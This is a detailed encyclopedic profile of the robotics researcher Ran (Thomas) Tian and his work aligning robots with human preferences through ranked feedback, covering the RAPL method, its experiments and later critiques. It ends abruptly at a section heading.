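# Ran (Thomas) Tian: research on aligning robots with human preferences

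## Career, collaborators and stated position

Ran Tian, who also publishes as Thomas Tian, is a robotics researcher who works on making robots and self-driving cars behave the way people want. As of September 2026, he was a research scientist in the Autonomous Systems and Physical AI Research group (ASPIRE) at the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA Research's *Thomas Tian*. Many robots now learn by copying recorded human actions, but a robot that copies them well can still do things its user dislikes. Much of Tian's recent work is about correcting this after the main training, usually by having people rank the robot's behaviors from best to worst.

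### Education and posts

Tian earned bachelor's degrees in aerospace engineering from the University of Michigan (2016) and mechanical engineering from Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2017), then a master's in robotics from Michigan (2019), according to the author biography in Tian, Li, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2020), *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network*. The UM-SJTU Joint Institute, which the two universities run, includes him in its class of 2017.

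His early papers are about self-driving cars and have little to do with learning from people. Tian, Li and colleagues (2018) used game theory to work out how such a car should enter a roundabout, and the 2020 journal paper extended the approach to several kinds of intersection without traffic lights. The approach sorts drivers by how many steps ahead they reason about each other. A level-1 driver is cautious and yields, while a level-2 driver expects others to yield and drives aggressively, though still rationally. Tian and colleagues simulated 2,000 drives for each setting through a model of a Los Angeles neighborhood. A car that estimated the other drivers' levels as it went did better than one with a fixed rule for yielding.

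In one failure, the car with the fixed rule stopped inside a roundabout for a vehicle that was still far away. The aggressive driver on its left expected it to keep going, and the two collided. The extra caution made the car less safe because other drivers didn't expect it. To tune the rule, the researchers wrote a penalty score by hand, with a weight of 10 on a collision, 5 on a deadlock and 1 on a term for slow driving. Tian's later work largely replaces hand-picked numbers like these with people's judgments.

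For the doctorate he moved to UC Berkeley and the group of Masayoshi Tomizuka, whose field is the control of mechanical systems. Tomizuka has advised more than 160 doctoral students since 1974, as Chen (2026), in *Tomizuka Fest 2026*, recounts. The second adviser was Andrea Bajcsy, who finished a Berkeley PhD in 2022 and now leads the Interactive and Trustworthy Robotics Lab, or Intent Lab, at Carnegie Mellon, according to the CMU Robotics Institute. The CMU Intent Lab lists Tian as a co-advised student from 2022 to 2025, with a thesis titled *Towards Safe & Aligned Embodied AI in the Era of Robotics Foundation Models*. ("Embodied" means that the AI controls a physical body, such as a robot arm or a car. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that engineers then adapt to many tasks.)

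Tian's personal page lists two papers he wrote with the roboticist Anca Dragan, one from 2022 on safety guarantees for robots working near people and one from 2023 on how people learn while they interact with a robot. He wrote *What Matters to You?* (2024) with the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik. That paper introduced RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-Based Learning), a method that uses human feedback to shape how a robot encodes what its cameras record. Tian is first author of all three papers, and Bajcsy and Tomizuka are co-authors of each.

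Tian did much of the driving work in industry. Tian describes a long-term internship at Waymo, the self-driving company, that began in 2022 and ran alongside the PhD. It involved initially training motion models, adjusting them to human preferences, and distilling them, which means compressing a large model into one small enough to run on the car. Tian also interned at NVIDIA, the self-driving company WeRide, Honda Research Institute and Qualcomm AI Research.

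Public pages differ slightly on when Tian finished his PhD. In September 2025 his own page still described him as a PhD student looking for a research job or a postdoc. By February 2026 the CMU Intent Lab listed him among its alumni, with NVIDIA as his next employer, and by September 2026 NVIDIA Research listed his PhD as complete. He probably moved to NVIDIA in the second half of 2025, unless his personal page was out of date.

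Other researchers also publish as Ran Tian, so a search on the name alone returns papers that aren't his. NVIDIA lists him under two names, and its staff biography gives both. NVIDIA Research's Ran Tian page lists four papers, including Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that reasons before it acts. Its Thomas Tian page lists a 2025 survey of ways to train driving models beyond copying. *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge*, a 2024 driving paper, appears both on the Ran Tian page and in Tian's own list.

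### Awards

Most of Tian's honors date from 2024. Qualcomm's *2024 North America Program Details* lists him and Chenfeng Xu, a Berkeley co-author on *What Matters to You?*, as one of 16 winning teams for the Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship. Their proposal was about generating road maps on the fly, not about aligning robots with human preferences. The same year, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference named Tian one of 15 "Stars of Tomorrow", a list of AI researchers under 30. He told the UM-SJTU Joint Institute that he hoped to keep working on embodied intelligence and to contribute to AI development in China.

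He was also one of 30 RSS Pioneers at a workshop for senior PhD students and early-career researchers, held in Delft in July 2024 alongside the conference Robotics: Science and Systems. His speaker biography in the University of Maryland's *Future Leaders in Robotics and AI Seminar* (2025) also lists a Baidu AI Fellowship, which his own page does not. His page does list "Microsoft Future Leaders in Robotics and AI", which seems to refer to the Maryland seminar series. Each speaker in the series gives a 20-minute talk and receives a small honorarium, according to the University of Maryland's *Future Leaders in Robotics and AI*.

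Tian's best-known prize is the best conference paper award that *Open X-Embodiment* won at ICRA 2024, one of the main robotics conferences. The project pooled robot data from many laboratories and trained models on it. The award was one of two in that category, and IEEE RAS's *RAS Congratulates the Honorees at the ICRA 2024 Awards Ceremony* (2024) lists some 280 authors alphabetically, including Tian, Tomizuka and Malik. Tian can fairly be called a contributor to a prize-winning dataset, but the alphabetical list doesn't show how much he contributed.

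### Copying, ranking and the bag of chips

A set of lecture slides from the last year of the PhD, which Bajcsy's website hosts, is the fullest statement of how Tian thinks about the field. Tian, in *Towards Safe and Aligned Embodied AI*, begins with imitation learning, also called behavior cloning, which he sums up as "Let's remember what the expert did and copy them!" The training data are recordings. Each one holds a context such as an instruction, a first observation $o_0$, and the sequence of actions $a^*_{0:T}$ that the expert then took. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make those actions as probable as possible:

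$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[P_\theta(a^*_{0:T} \mid o_0, \text{context})\right]$$

A visuomotor policy is a model that takes camera images as observations and outputs movements. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called the visual representation, and the rest of the model uses those numbers instead of the image. The newest designs are vision-language-action models, which also take in text, so a user can tell the robot what to do.

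In Tian's running example, a user says "Hand me a bag of chips", and the robot picks up the bag but crushes the chips. The robot has done what the user literally asked, and its motion may be very close to a demonstration. The formula rewards closeness to the expert's actions and has no term for the state of the chips, so it can penalize a slightly tighter grip that ruins them no more than a slight change in the arm's path that nobody would notice. The slides include similar cases, such as a robot that dips its gripper into the drinking water while picking up a cup.

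Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual repair for chatbots and image generators, and Tian sets it out in five steps:

1. Train a model by imitation.
2. Sample several behaviors from it, say three ways of picking up the bag.
3. Ask a person for a preference ranking, which orders them from better to worse.
4. Fit a reward function, a formula that scores behaviors, so that its scores agree with the ranking.
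5. Train the model further to earn as much of that reward as it can.

According to Tian, robots have gained much less from learning from human preferences than chatbots have. A reward function that works from video needs an impractical number of human rankings to work well. The last step of training is also difficult because the model improves by trial and error, and a robot in someone's kitchen usually has no accurate simulator to practice in.

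Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't need a simulator. It uses pairs of behaviors to make the actions people preferred more probable relative to the ones they rejected, with no separate reinforcement learning stage. But it needs a number of rankings that Tian calls "huge". Human effort is therefore the bottleneck with or without a simulator, and RAPL is meant to reduce that effort.

### Imitation as a proxy

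Tian gave a talk under the same title as the slides in an online seminar on April 25, 2025. In the abstract, which the University of Maryland published, he writes that robotics foundation models learn complex tasks from massive data but "don't inherently become better at doing what humans prefer", and often get worse at it. His reason is that the objectives that suit large-scale training are only proxies for what users and other stakeholders care about. He argues that a model that optimizes an incomplete objective will behave undesirably at best and dangerously at worst.

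Tian's slides list reasons to think more data will solve the problem. Companies now collect robot data commercially, models and training code are open, fine-tuning is getting cheap, and performance seems to improve with scale. He then asks whether collecting more data is the shortest path to general-purpose robots, and responds with the chips example.

Tian's weaker claim, that scale alone doesn't give people what they prefer, follows fairly directly from the training objective. If the demonstrations and the score don't indicate which mistakes matter, there is no particular reason for a larger model to avoid the bad ones. It might still learn to avoid some of them if the demonstrators were careful and the data rich enough, which is the best argument for simply collecting more data. The stronger claim, that these models often become less inclined to follow preferences, requires measuring the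 same kind of model before and after scaling, and the slides don't include such a measurement. Their comparison of traffic simulators suggests that size helps, since Tian reports that preference alignment made a model with about a million parameters perform as well as one a hundred times larger. That is a good argument for using alignment instead of a larger model, but it isn't evidence that the larger model was worse.

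His second point is about what the robot encodes. If an encoder trained on general images gives nearly the same numbers for a gentle grasp and a crushing one, a reward computed from those numbers will barely separate the two, however carefully people rank them. Tian therefore wants robot representations to capture "what 'matters' to us", and would use the limited human feedback for that before fitting any reward. Most of his work on robot arms tests whether this works better than learning the reward directly.

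Preference feedback is only the middle part of Tian's research program. On his personal page, he divides the life of a robotics foundation model into training, fine-tuning and deployment, each with its own safety problem. The problem in training is to find out which data produce the desired abilities. In fine-tuning, it is to align the model with people. In deployment, the model must run in real time, detect situations unlike anything in its training data, and hand control to a fallback when they occur. The slides sketch one such safeguard, a second model that monitors the robot and flags failures other than collisions, such as the gripper in the water.

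### Control theory inside large models

Tian's training in control shows most clearly in what he would like to see next. Classical control treats a robot's task as an explicit optimization. In the form Tian uses, the robot looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule that picks an action in each state $s$, that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} r\big(s_{t+\tau}, \pi(s_{t+\tau})\big) + V(s_{t+T})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(s_{t+\tau} \in \text{safe set}) \ge \Delta$$

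Here $r$ is the reward at each step, $V$ is the value of the state where the plan ends, and $\Delta$ is the minimum probability of staying safe that the designer will accept. The solver also needs a model of how each action changes the state. This method works well when engineers can write down the state, the other agents and the dynamics. They could do that for the simulated intersections of 2020, but there is no ready-made description of a kitchen.

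In his slides, Tian presents the history of the field as a series of compromises with that fact. At first, engineers defined every symbol by hand. In what he calls Autonomy 1.0, they added learned parts, such as predictors of human motion. In Autonomy 2.0, a foundation model works from raw sensor data and language, while a conventional controller with hand-defined symbols runs beside it. He proposes generalizing the control methods so that they too can work on raw sensor data and language, a stage he labels "Autonomy 3.0 ?".

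RLHF is his main example of how this might go. Beside the fifth step, in which the model maximizes a reward, he writes that model-based principles "come back". The reward in that step plays the role of $r$ in the control problem, except that it comes from people's rankings instead of an engineer's choice of 10, 5 and 1. The analogy is good but covers only half of the formula, because the five steps include nothing like the constraint on the right. A model that earns a high average reward may therefore still leave the safe set more often than $\Delta$ allows. Tian's sketch of deployment does include a safety filter, which overrides dangerous actions and would have to supply the constraint separately.

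### What "alignment" means here

Tian uses "alignment" to mean a match between what a robot does and what the people around it prefer. He sees safety as more than avoiding crashes, and Bajcsy taught the same view in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety*, a graduate course at Carnegie Mellon in spring 2025. The course starts from the observation that people commonly equate robot safety with collision avoidance, and it assigned one of Tian's papers for its session on alignment.

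Elsewhere in AI safety, "alignment" often refers to the worry that very capable systems could pursue their own goals and escape human control. Tian doesn't discuss that worry, regulation or governance in the slides, the Maryland abstract or the personal page, so his use of the term shouldn't be taken as a view on catastrophic risk. The slides also don't specify whose preferences should count when people disagree. The abstract mentions "users and stakeholders", but in the chip example a single end user does all the ranking.

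## Learning what matters to a user: the method and its simulated tests

Standard RLHF trains a single network to turn an image into a reward, so the rankings have to teach it both which parts of the image matter and how good each situation is. RAPL is based on the idea that this is why RLHF needs so many rankings when the reward has to work from video. It uses the rankings only to learn which parts of the image matter. It then computes the reward with a fixed formula, which scores the robot by how closely its video resembles a video of the task done well.

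In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the method only in simulation. They presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) added more simulated comparisons and applied the method to a physical robot arm.

### Ranking three videos

Tian and colleagues assume that the user has an internal counterpart to the robot's encoder $\phi_R$. This counterpart, $\phi_H$, keeps what is relevant to the task and drops the rest. Nobody can read $\phi_H$ out of a person's head, so they needed a way to compare two encoders without looking inside them. They adapted one from the cognitive scientists Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths, which describes an encoder by the similarity judgments it produces. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between videos $i$ and $j$ once an encoder $\phi$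 has turned them into numbers. The representation space of $\phi$ is the set of all triplets in which the first video is closer to the second than to the third:

$$S_\phi = \{(i, j, k) : d_{ij} < d_{ik}\}$$

Representation alignment then means choosing $\phi_R$ so that $S_{\phi_R}$ differs as little as possible from $S_{\phi_H}$.

The full set is infinite, so RAPL works from a sample. The user ranks three videos from best to worst. The best one becomes the anchor, and RAPL assumes the second-best is more similar to it than the worst is. In the bag-of-chips example, the anchor might show the robot holding the bag by its edges, the second video a clumsier grip on the edges, and the third the robot squeezing the middle. If the encoder initially places the first and third close together, training has to move them apart.

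RAPL infers similarity from users' preferences rather than asking users to judge it directly. It relies on the principle, stated in Tian's slides, that "two equally preferred behaviors should have similar feature representations". This is a strong assumption, because a user might dislike a crushed bag and a dropped bag equally but see them as quite different mistakes.

### From distances to a probability

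The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, turns the two distances into the probability that the user would give this ranking:

$$P = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}}}{e^{-d_{ij}} + e^{-d_{ik}}}$$

Suppose the second-best video is at a distance of 0.5 from the anchor and the worst at 1.5. Then $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$ and $e^{-1.5} \approx 0.223$, so the probability is $0.607 / 0.830 \approx 0.73$. The probability depends only on the gap between the distances. If training widens the gap from 1 to 2, the probability rises to about 0.88. Training adjusts the encoder to maximize the sum of these probabilities over all the ranked triplets.

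In the main simulations, the encoder was ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. The researchers replaced its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers, and trained only that layer. The new layer can only recombine features that the network already detects. If the earlier layers gave identical outputs for an intact bag and a crushed one, no number of triplets could train the new layer to tell them apart.

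### Optimal transport between two videos

The distance has to compare whole videos, whose frames may not line up one to one. RAPL uses optimal transport, which measures how far apart two sets of points are by the cheapest way of moving one onto the other. Each video becomes a set of $T$ points, one per frame, and each point carries $1/T$ of the total weight. A transport plan $\mu$ specifies how much weight moves from frame $t$ of one video to frame $t'$ of the other. The cost $c$ of a move is the difference between the two frames' representations, for example their cosine distance, which runs from 0 for lists of numbers that point the same way to 2 for opposite ones. If $o_i^t$ is frame $t$ of video $i$, the distance between videos $i$ and $j$ is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

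$$d_{ij} = \min_\mu \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{t'=1}^{T} c\big(\phi(o_i^t), \phi(o_j^{t'})\big)\, \mu_{t,t'}$$

If two videos have two frames each, each frame carries half of its video's weight. Matching the frames in order has costs of 0.4 and 0.6 per unit of weight, and matching them crosswise has costs of 1.2 and 1.4. The total cost is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$ in order and 1.3 crosswise. The distance is the smaller total, 0.5, as in the triplet above. For real videos, the researchers use the Sinkhorn algorithm to solve a slightly smoothed version of the problem, which is much faster than solving it exactly.

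The 2024 extension defines this distance with a minus sign in front. The minus sign would turn the 0.73 into 0.27 and train the encoder to push similar videos apart, so it is almost certainly a misprint.

### The reward

Once the encoder has learned from the triplets, the researchers freeze it and use the same matching to score the robot. Frame $t$ of the robot's video $\mathbf{o}_R$ earns

$$r(o_R^t) = -\sum_{t'=1}^{T} c\big(\phi_R(o_R^t), \phi_R(o_+^{t'})\big)\, \mu^*_{t,t'}$$

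where $\mathbf{o}_+$ is a video of the task done well and $\mu^*$ is the cheapest plan between the two. In the two-frame example the rewards are −0.2 and −0.3, which add up to minus the distance. Reinforcement learning then changes the robot's behavior to raise the total. The score covers every frame, so the robot gets much more guidance than it would from a single verdict on success or failure.

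The researchers supplied ten expert video demonstrations for each task, and RAPL matched each attempt by the robot to the closest of them. RAPL needs few rankings partly because these videos already show what success looks like, which RLHF has to infer from the rankings alone. In an appendix to the conference paper, the researchers describe the demonstrations as preferred videos from the ranked collection, so they may need no extra labeling. But something still has to perform the task well ten times before the robot can start learning.

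### Pushing objects in a toy world

The "user" in every simulated test was a program that knew the true reward. The first two tasks took place in X-Magical, a simple two-dimensional world in which a robot pushes objects into a goal region. In the avoiding task, the simulated user wanted the robot and the object to stay out of an off-limits zone, and the program computed

$$r^* = -d_{\text{goal}} - 2 \cdot \mathbb{1}[d_{\text{zone}} < d_{\text{safety}}]$$

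where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the object's distance from the goal, $d_{\text{zone}}$ is its distance from the zone, and the last term subtracts 2 whenever the object comes too close. In the grouping task, the user wanted two objects pushed to the goal together instead of one at a time. The program ranked triplets by these rewards, and both RAPL and RLHF learned from the same 150 triplets.

Simulating the user with a program makes it easy to vary the number of rankings and to check the learned reward against the true one. It also removes much of what makes human feedback hard to use, such as inconsistent answers. The authors listed noisy feedback among the problems still to solve. They also assembled the pool of videos so that its true rewards were spread roughly evenly. An experimenter couldn't do that directly with a real user, because the user's reward is what the experimenter is trying to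 learn.

Robots trained with RAPL succeeded in about 80% of attempts at the avoiding task and 60% at the grouping task, roughly the same as robots trained on the true reward. They learned the avoiding task faster, reaching 70% success after 10 rounds of training, compared with 100 rounds for robots trained on the true reward. This is probably because the expert videos show a route to the goal, while the true reward mostly measures the distance to it.

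One alternative learned from 500 demonstrations using temporal cycle consistency, which matches corresponding moments in different videos and so captures progress toward the goal. It gave high rewards to robots that moved toward the goal straight through the off-limits zone. When the researchers removed the grouping preference so that only progress counted, it and RAPL had similar final success rates. RLHF came closer to RAPL in this environment, and its rewards for the example videos were nearly as good.

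### The robot arm

The gap was much larger in IsaacGym, a more realistic physics simulator, where a Franka arm had to push two objects together across a table. With 150 triplets, RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, again close to the result with the true reward, while no alternative got much above 10%. A harder version, called clutter, added four cubes and irrelevant differences in color. The simulated user wanted the arm to move only the two rectangular blocks, which meant grasping one and pushing the other with it. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time, and the alternatives again succeeded about 10% of the time at most.

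Most of these alternatives used the same optimal transport reward and differed only in the encoder. The most informative is plain ImageNet, which used the same ResNet-18 network as RAPL but was not trained on the triplets. Its failure is good evidence that the triplets explain RAPL's better results, since both methods used optimal transport and the expert videos.

Tian and colleagues also compared each learned reward with the true reward over 100 videos, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when two rewards give the same ranking and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

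| Learned reward | Franka, grouping | Franka, clutter | Kuka, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| RLHF | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Masked visual pretraining, fine-tuned on task images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Masked visual pretraining | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| R3M (encoder trained on first-person human video) | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Plain ImageNet | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

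RAPL leads in every column, but the success rates are better evidence than the correlations. RLHF's correlation in grouping was 0.38, well above zero, yet the arm almost never succeeded with it. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, found the same mismatch in X-Magical, where some of their rewards that ranked videos more accurately trained worse robots. They suggest that a reward can be right almost everywhere but wrong in one small, critical situation.

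All these policies received the true positions of the robot and the objects instead of images. That makes the comparison fair, because only the reward differs between methods. But it also means the simulations tested a visual reward without training a visuomotor policy.

### How much feedback it saves

RAPL's performance fell gradually as the researchers cut the number of triplets. The arm succeeded about 65% of the time with 100 triplets, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Even with 25 triplets, RAPL did far better than RLHF did with 150.

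The researchers then gave RLHF 300 rankings, and it improved slightly. They report that RAPL with 150 rankings still outperformed it "by 75%". This can't mean percentage points, because RAPL's success rate was about 70%. It could mean that RAPL's rate was 75% higher than RLHF's, which would put RLHF at about 40%, or that RLHF's rate was 75% lower than RAPL's, which would put it at about 18%. The second reading fits better, because RLHF improved only slightly from 10%.

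Heat maps of which parts of the image influenced each encoder suggest why RLHF struggled. With 150 rankings, its network relied heavily on the robot arm and the background. With 300, it shifted somewhat toward the objects but still relied a lot on the arm. RAPL's encoder relied mostly on the objects, the point of contact and the goal region. This fits the original diagnosis that a few hundred rankings are too few to teach a network which parts of an image matter and what the user prefers at the same time. The authors accept that RLHF might catch up with more data, but they didn't test how much it would need.

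An encoder that mostly ignores the arm should also work for a different arm. The researchers trained the reward on videos of the Franka, then used it without further training to teach a Kuka arm. RAPL again came close to the true reward, while the alternatives had almost no success. In X-Magical, they moved the grouping reward from a robot with a short stick to one with a medium stick, and success rose from about 60% to 80%. The longer stick is better at keeping objects together, and a reward that favored moving like the short-stick robot would probably have wasted that advantage.

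### A human-like representation or a useful reward?

Tian and colleagues present RAPL as a way to align the robot's representation with the user's. The simulations can't establish that it does this, because the simulated user was a formula over positions and distances and had no visual representation $\phi_H$ to match.

Triplets from a real person wouldn't settle the question either. An encoder that reduced each video to a single number, its total reward, would get every triplet right, because the second-best video is always closer in reward to the best than the worst is. But it would be nothing like human vision. RAPL's encoder can't do exactly this, since it works frame by frame and outputs 32 numbers, but its training objective doesn't favor a rich representation over one that just encodes reward.

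The heat maps and the transfer to the Kuka are the best evidence that the encoder learned something richer than a reward. But a good reward for pushing objects would also depend on the objects and the goal and ignore the arm. A more direct test would be to ask people how similar videos look to them, regardless of which they prefer, and compare their answers with the encoder's distances.

For a single task and a single user, the robot only needs a useful reward. Once the user wants something new, it matters whether RAPL has learned a human-like representation, which should carry over to the new preference, or one that only encodes the old reward, which would have to be relearned. The simulations don't show which of the two RAPL learns, because they changed the robot between training and testing but kept the preference the same.

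### Criticism and later work

Mattson and colleagues came closest to testing RAPL independently. They trained an encoder on RAPL-style triplets in X-Magical, using videos of good and bad attempts by three robot bodies, and tested it on a fourth. The triplet method did worse than RLHF, scoring 0.44 against 0.80 on Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings. Robots trained with the triplet method also performed poorly.

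They replaced RAPL's optimal transport with a simple distance to an average goal image, so this isn't a replication. They name that change and the mixed quality of the videos as possible causes of the result. RLHF also had 5,000 labels, over 30 times as many as in Tian's experiments. The result therefore doesn't contradict RAPL's advantage when labels are scarce, but it suggests that triplets alone aren't enough to produce a good reward.

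Optimal transport treats a video as an unordered set of frames, so a robot that goes through the right situations in the wrong order can earn full reward. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, name RAPL among the methods with this flaw and construct a case in which a robot that visits every subgoal in reverse order scores as well as one that does the task correctly. Their alternative, ORCA, rewards a robot for covering the steps of a demonstration in order. On ten simulated tasks with demonstrations that sped up partway through, robots trained with optimal transport earned on average 4% of the expert's return, and robots trained with ORCA earned 50%.

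Those robots used a standard image encoder without preference training, and Tian's experiments had already shown that optimal transport does badly with such encoders. The 4% therefore doesn't measure how well RAPL works. But the optimal transport formula itself ignores the order of frames, and a better encoder that processes one frame at a time can't change that. In Tian's tests, the optimal plan between two good videos did match their frames in order, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) describes another drawback. Each frame's score depends on the whole video, so the same situation can earn different rewards in different attempts.

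Direct reward learning has also continued, including in Tomizuka's own group. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) ask people to compare pairs of single images and fit a reward directly to their answers. They then use this reward to adjust a diffusion policy, a model that produces movements by starting with random ones and gradually removing the noise. A penalty for changing the original policy too much helps keep the robot from forgetting its task.

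The larger change since RAPL is toward reward models that engineers train once and reuse on many robots. One, RoboReward, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on Open X-Embodiment, the pooled dataset to which Tian contributed. It takes a video and an instruction and outputs a score from 1 to 5. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) includes a test of RoboReward on opening a simulated microwave, where it beat a plain success-or-failure signal but did worse than every method that scored each step, as RAPL does. *Robometer* (2026) introduces a model that learns from comparisons between whole videos. On unfamiliar datasets, it picked the better of two attempts more accurately than a method that gave a general-purpose GPT model only the final frames.

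These models could spare each user most of the ranking, but they can make the kind of mistake that RAPL was meant to prevent. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion in a pot put an egg on the pot and left the onion on the table. Competing reward models gave the attempt high scores, apparently because the scene and the motion looked roughly right. A general model's scores also mainly reflect whether the robot did the task. There is no obvious way for them to reflect that a particular user wants the bag held by its edges, unless someone puts that into the instruction.

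*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the representation from the reward, as RAPL does, but uses human feedback to learn the reward rather than the representation. Its encoder learns without labels by predicting how a robot's state will change from one moment to the next. The method learns rewards from labels that mark behavior as good or bad. It groups users with similar tastes and learns one reward per group. This addresses the problem of how to handle feedback from several people, which Tian and colleagues had left for later.

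Kim and colleagues train their encoder without preference labels because people's answers are noisy and each user gives only a few. They tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, whose state is a short list of numbers, nearly all relevant to the movement. A camera image is mostly background, and training an encoder only to predict what happens next does nothing to make it favor the part a user cares about. The case for using preference labels to train the encoder, as RAPL does, is therefore strongest for robots that work from images.

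## Tests on physical robots and with people

The simulated tests of RAPL used a program with fixed preferences as the user, but real people learn as they use a robot. Someone steering an unfamiliar robot arm misjudges how it will move at first, then adjusts. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues modeled this adjustment mathematically and built a robot designed to speed it up.

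### Modeling a person who learns

The model describes a person's current beliefs about the robot as a list of numbers, $\theta_t$. One of them might be how strongly the arm drifts to the side. The researchers assume that people act sensibly on their beliefs, with some noise. If the arm is in state $x$, the probability that the person gives command $u$ is

$$P(u \mid x; \theta_t) \propto e^{Q(x, u; \theta_t)}$$

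where $Q$ is the total reward the person would expect after that command if the beliefs were correct. Someone who doesn't know about the drift will aim straight at the target, so the commands reveal the mistake. After each step, the beliefs change in response to everything the person has seen and done so far:

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_0, x_{0:t+1}, u_{0:t})$$

Cognitive scientists have proposed several forms for $f$, such as Bayesian updating. Instead of choosing one, the researchers trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to learn $f$ from recordings of people getting used to a robot arm. The recordings contain movements and commands but no beliefs, so the researchers trained the model to find the $f$ that makes the commands most probable. This would generally require solving a new planning problem for every belief at every step. They avoided that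 by treating the arm's motion as linear and the person's reward as quadratic, which allowed them to use an efficient method from control theory.

The robot then plans with the person's beliefs as part of the state, alongside the position of the arm. The arm executes the average of the person's command $u_H$ and the robot's own command. When the robot is teaching, its reward at each step is

$$r = -\lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

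where $\theta^*$ holds the arm's true properties and $u$ is the command it executes. The first term penalizes the person's error and the second penalizes interference. If the person's estimate of the drift is off by 0.15, the error costs 0.0225 at every step until it goes away. Changing the motion by 0.2 for one step costs 0.04, so it pays off if it corrects the error at least two steps sooner.

In simulations, a robot that planned with the learned $f$ corrected people's beliefs about as fast as one that had the true $f$, and much faster than the simulated people learned alone.

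The researchers also simulated people whose goals could change. In one case, a person wanted to put an object in a tray without noticing that it was full. The robot was rewarded only for finishing the task with little interference, not for changing the person's mind. It still pushed hard toward the empty tray early on, because a person with the right goal would need less correction later. This helps if the robot's goal is right, as the researchers assumed. If it were wrong, the same planning would pull the person toward the robot's mistake, which is the reverse of what RAPL tries to do.

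### Ten people and a drifting arm

The user study tested only whether the robot could teach people how the arm moves. Twelve people first steered the arm without help, which supplied the data for $f$. A second group of ten then took part in the comparison. All participants were from the campus community, aged 18 to 34, and had a technical background.

Participants pointed a finger at a webcam to guide a Kinova Jaco arm through four goals in a diamond pattern. Software biased the arm along one of two directions. Each participant steered with teaching under one bias and without it under the other, making three attempts of about a minute under each. The order varied, and everyone practiced on the unbiased arm before each condition to reset their expectations.

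People's commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones when the robot taught them (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The robot taught by exaggerating the bias at first, and people then followed the intended path more closely. Teaching made no significant difference to people's ratings of their own performance (p = 0.689) or of how well they understood the robot (p = 0.299). The researchers suspect that the sessions were too short for people to notice the benefit.

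This is good evidence that a robot can change how people steer it within a few minutes. It is weaker evidence that they learned to steer it without its help, because the researchers measured their commands while the robot could still modify the motion. The learned $f$ was an average over the first twelve people, so the robot couldn't adapt to someone who learned differently.

### Twenty rankings become two hundred

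Tian and colleagues tested RAPL on a Franka arm with three tasks. The user wanted the arm to lift a cup by its handle without touching the inside, hold a bag of chips by its edges, and pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. The arm ran visuomotor policies that took input from two cameras, whereas the policies in simulation received exact positions.

For each task, the researchers trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations that covered several ways of doing it, then filmed the robot running the policy. The user ranked videos 20 times, and RAPL trained its encoder on those rankings. RAPL's reward scores a video by how closely it resembles a preferred one. The researchers used this reward to generate 200 synthetic rankings of the policy's behaviors as training data for DPO, which needs many rankings but no simulator.

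RAPL reduces the need for human rankings more than it reduces robot time, because it can only rank behaviors that the robot has already performed on camera. This still helps, since collecting 200 human rankings for one task takes about a day, according to the researchers.

They tested each policy in 15 random arrangements of the robot and objects. The policy proposed 100 motions, software grouped them into four kinds, and the arm executed a motion of the most probable kind. The user graded the result as good or bad, and the alignment score is the share of good results.

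| Source of the rankings used for DPO | Cup | Fork | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 human rankings, used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RLHF reward, from 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| RLHF reward, from 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Temporal cycle consistency | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Masked visual pretraining | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
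| R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

With 15 trials, the standard error is roughly 0.1 for each score and about 0.17 for the difference between two scores, so a gap of less than about 0.35 on a single task could easily be chance. RAPL's improvement on the cup is clearly larger than that, but its improvements of 0.3 on the fork and the bag are only suggestive by themselves.

Across the three tasks, each method had 45 trials. RAPL averaged 0.67 and the original policy 0.27, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. RLHF with the same 20 rankings also averaged 0.27, no better than the original policy. RLHF with 100 human rankings averaged 0.67, the same as RAPL, so neither can be ranked above the other. RLHF with 60 rankings averaged 0.50, which is too close to RAPL's score to rank the two firmly.

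### Five times less, or ten

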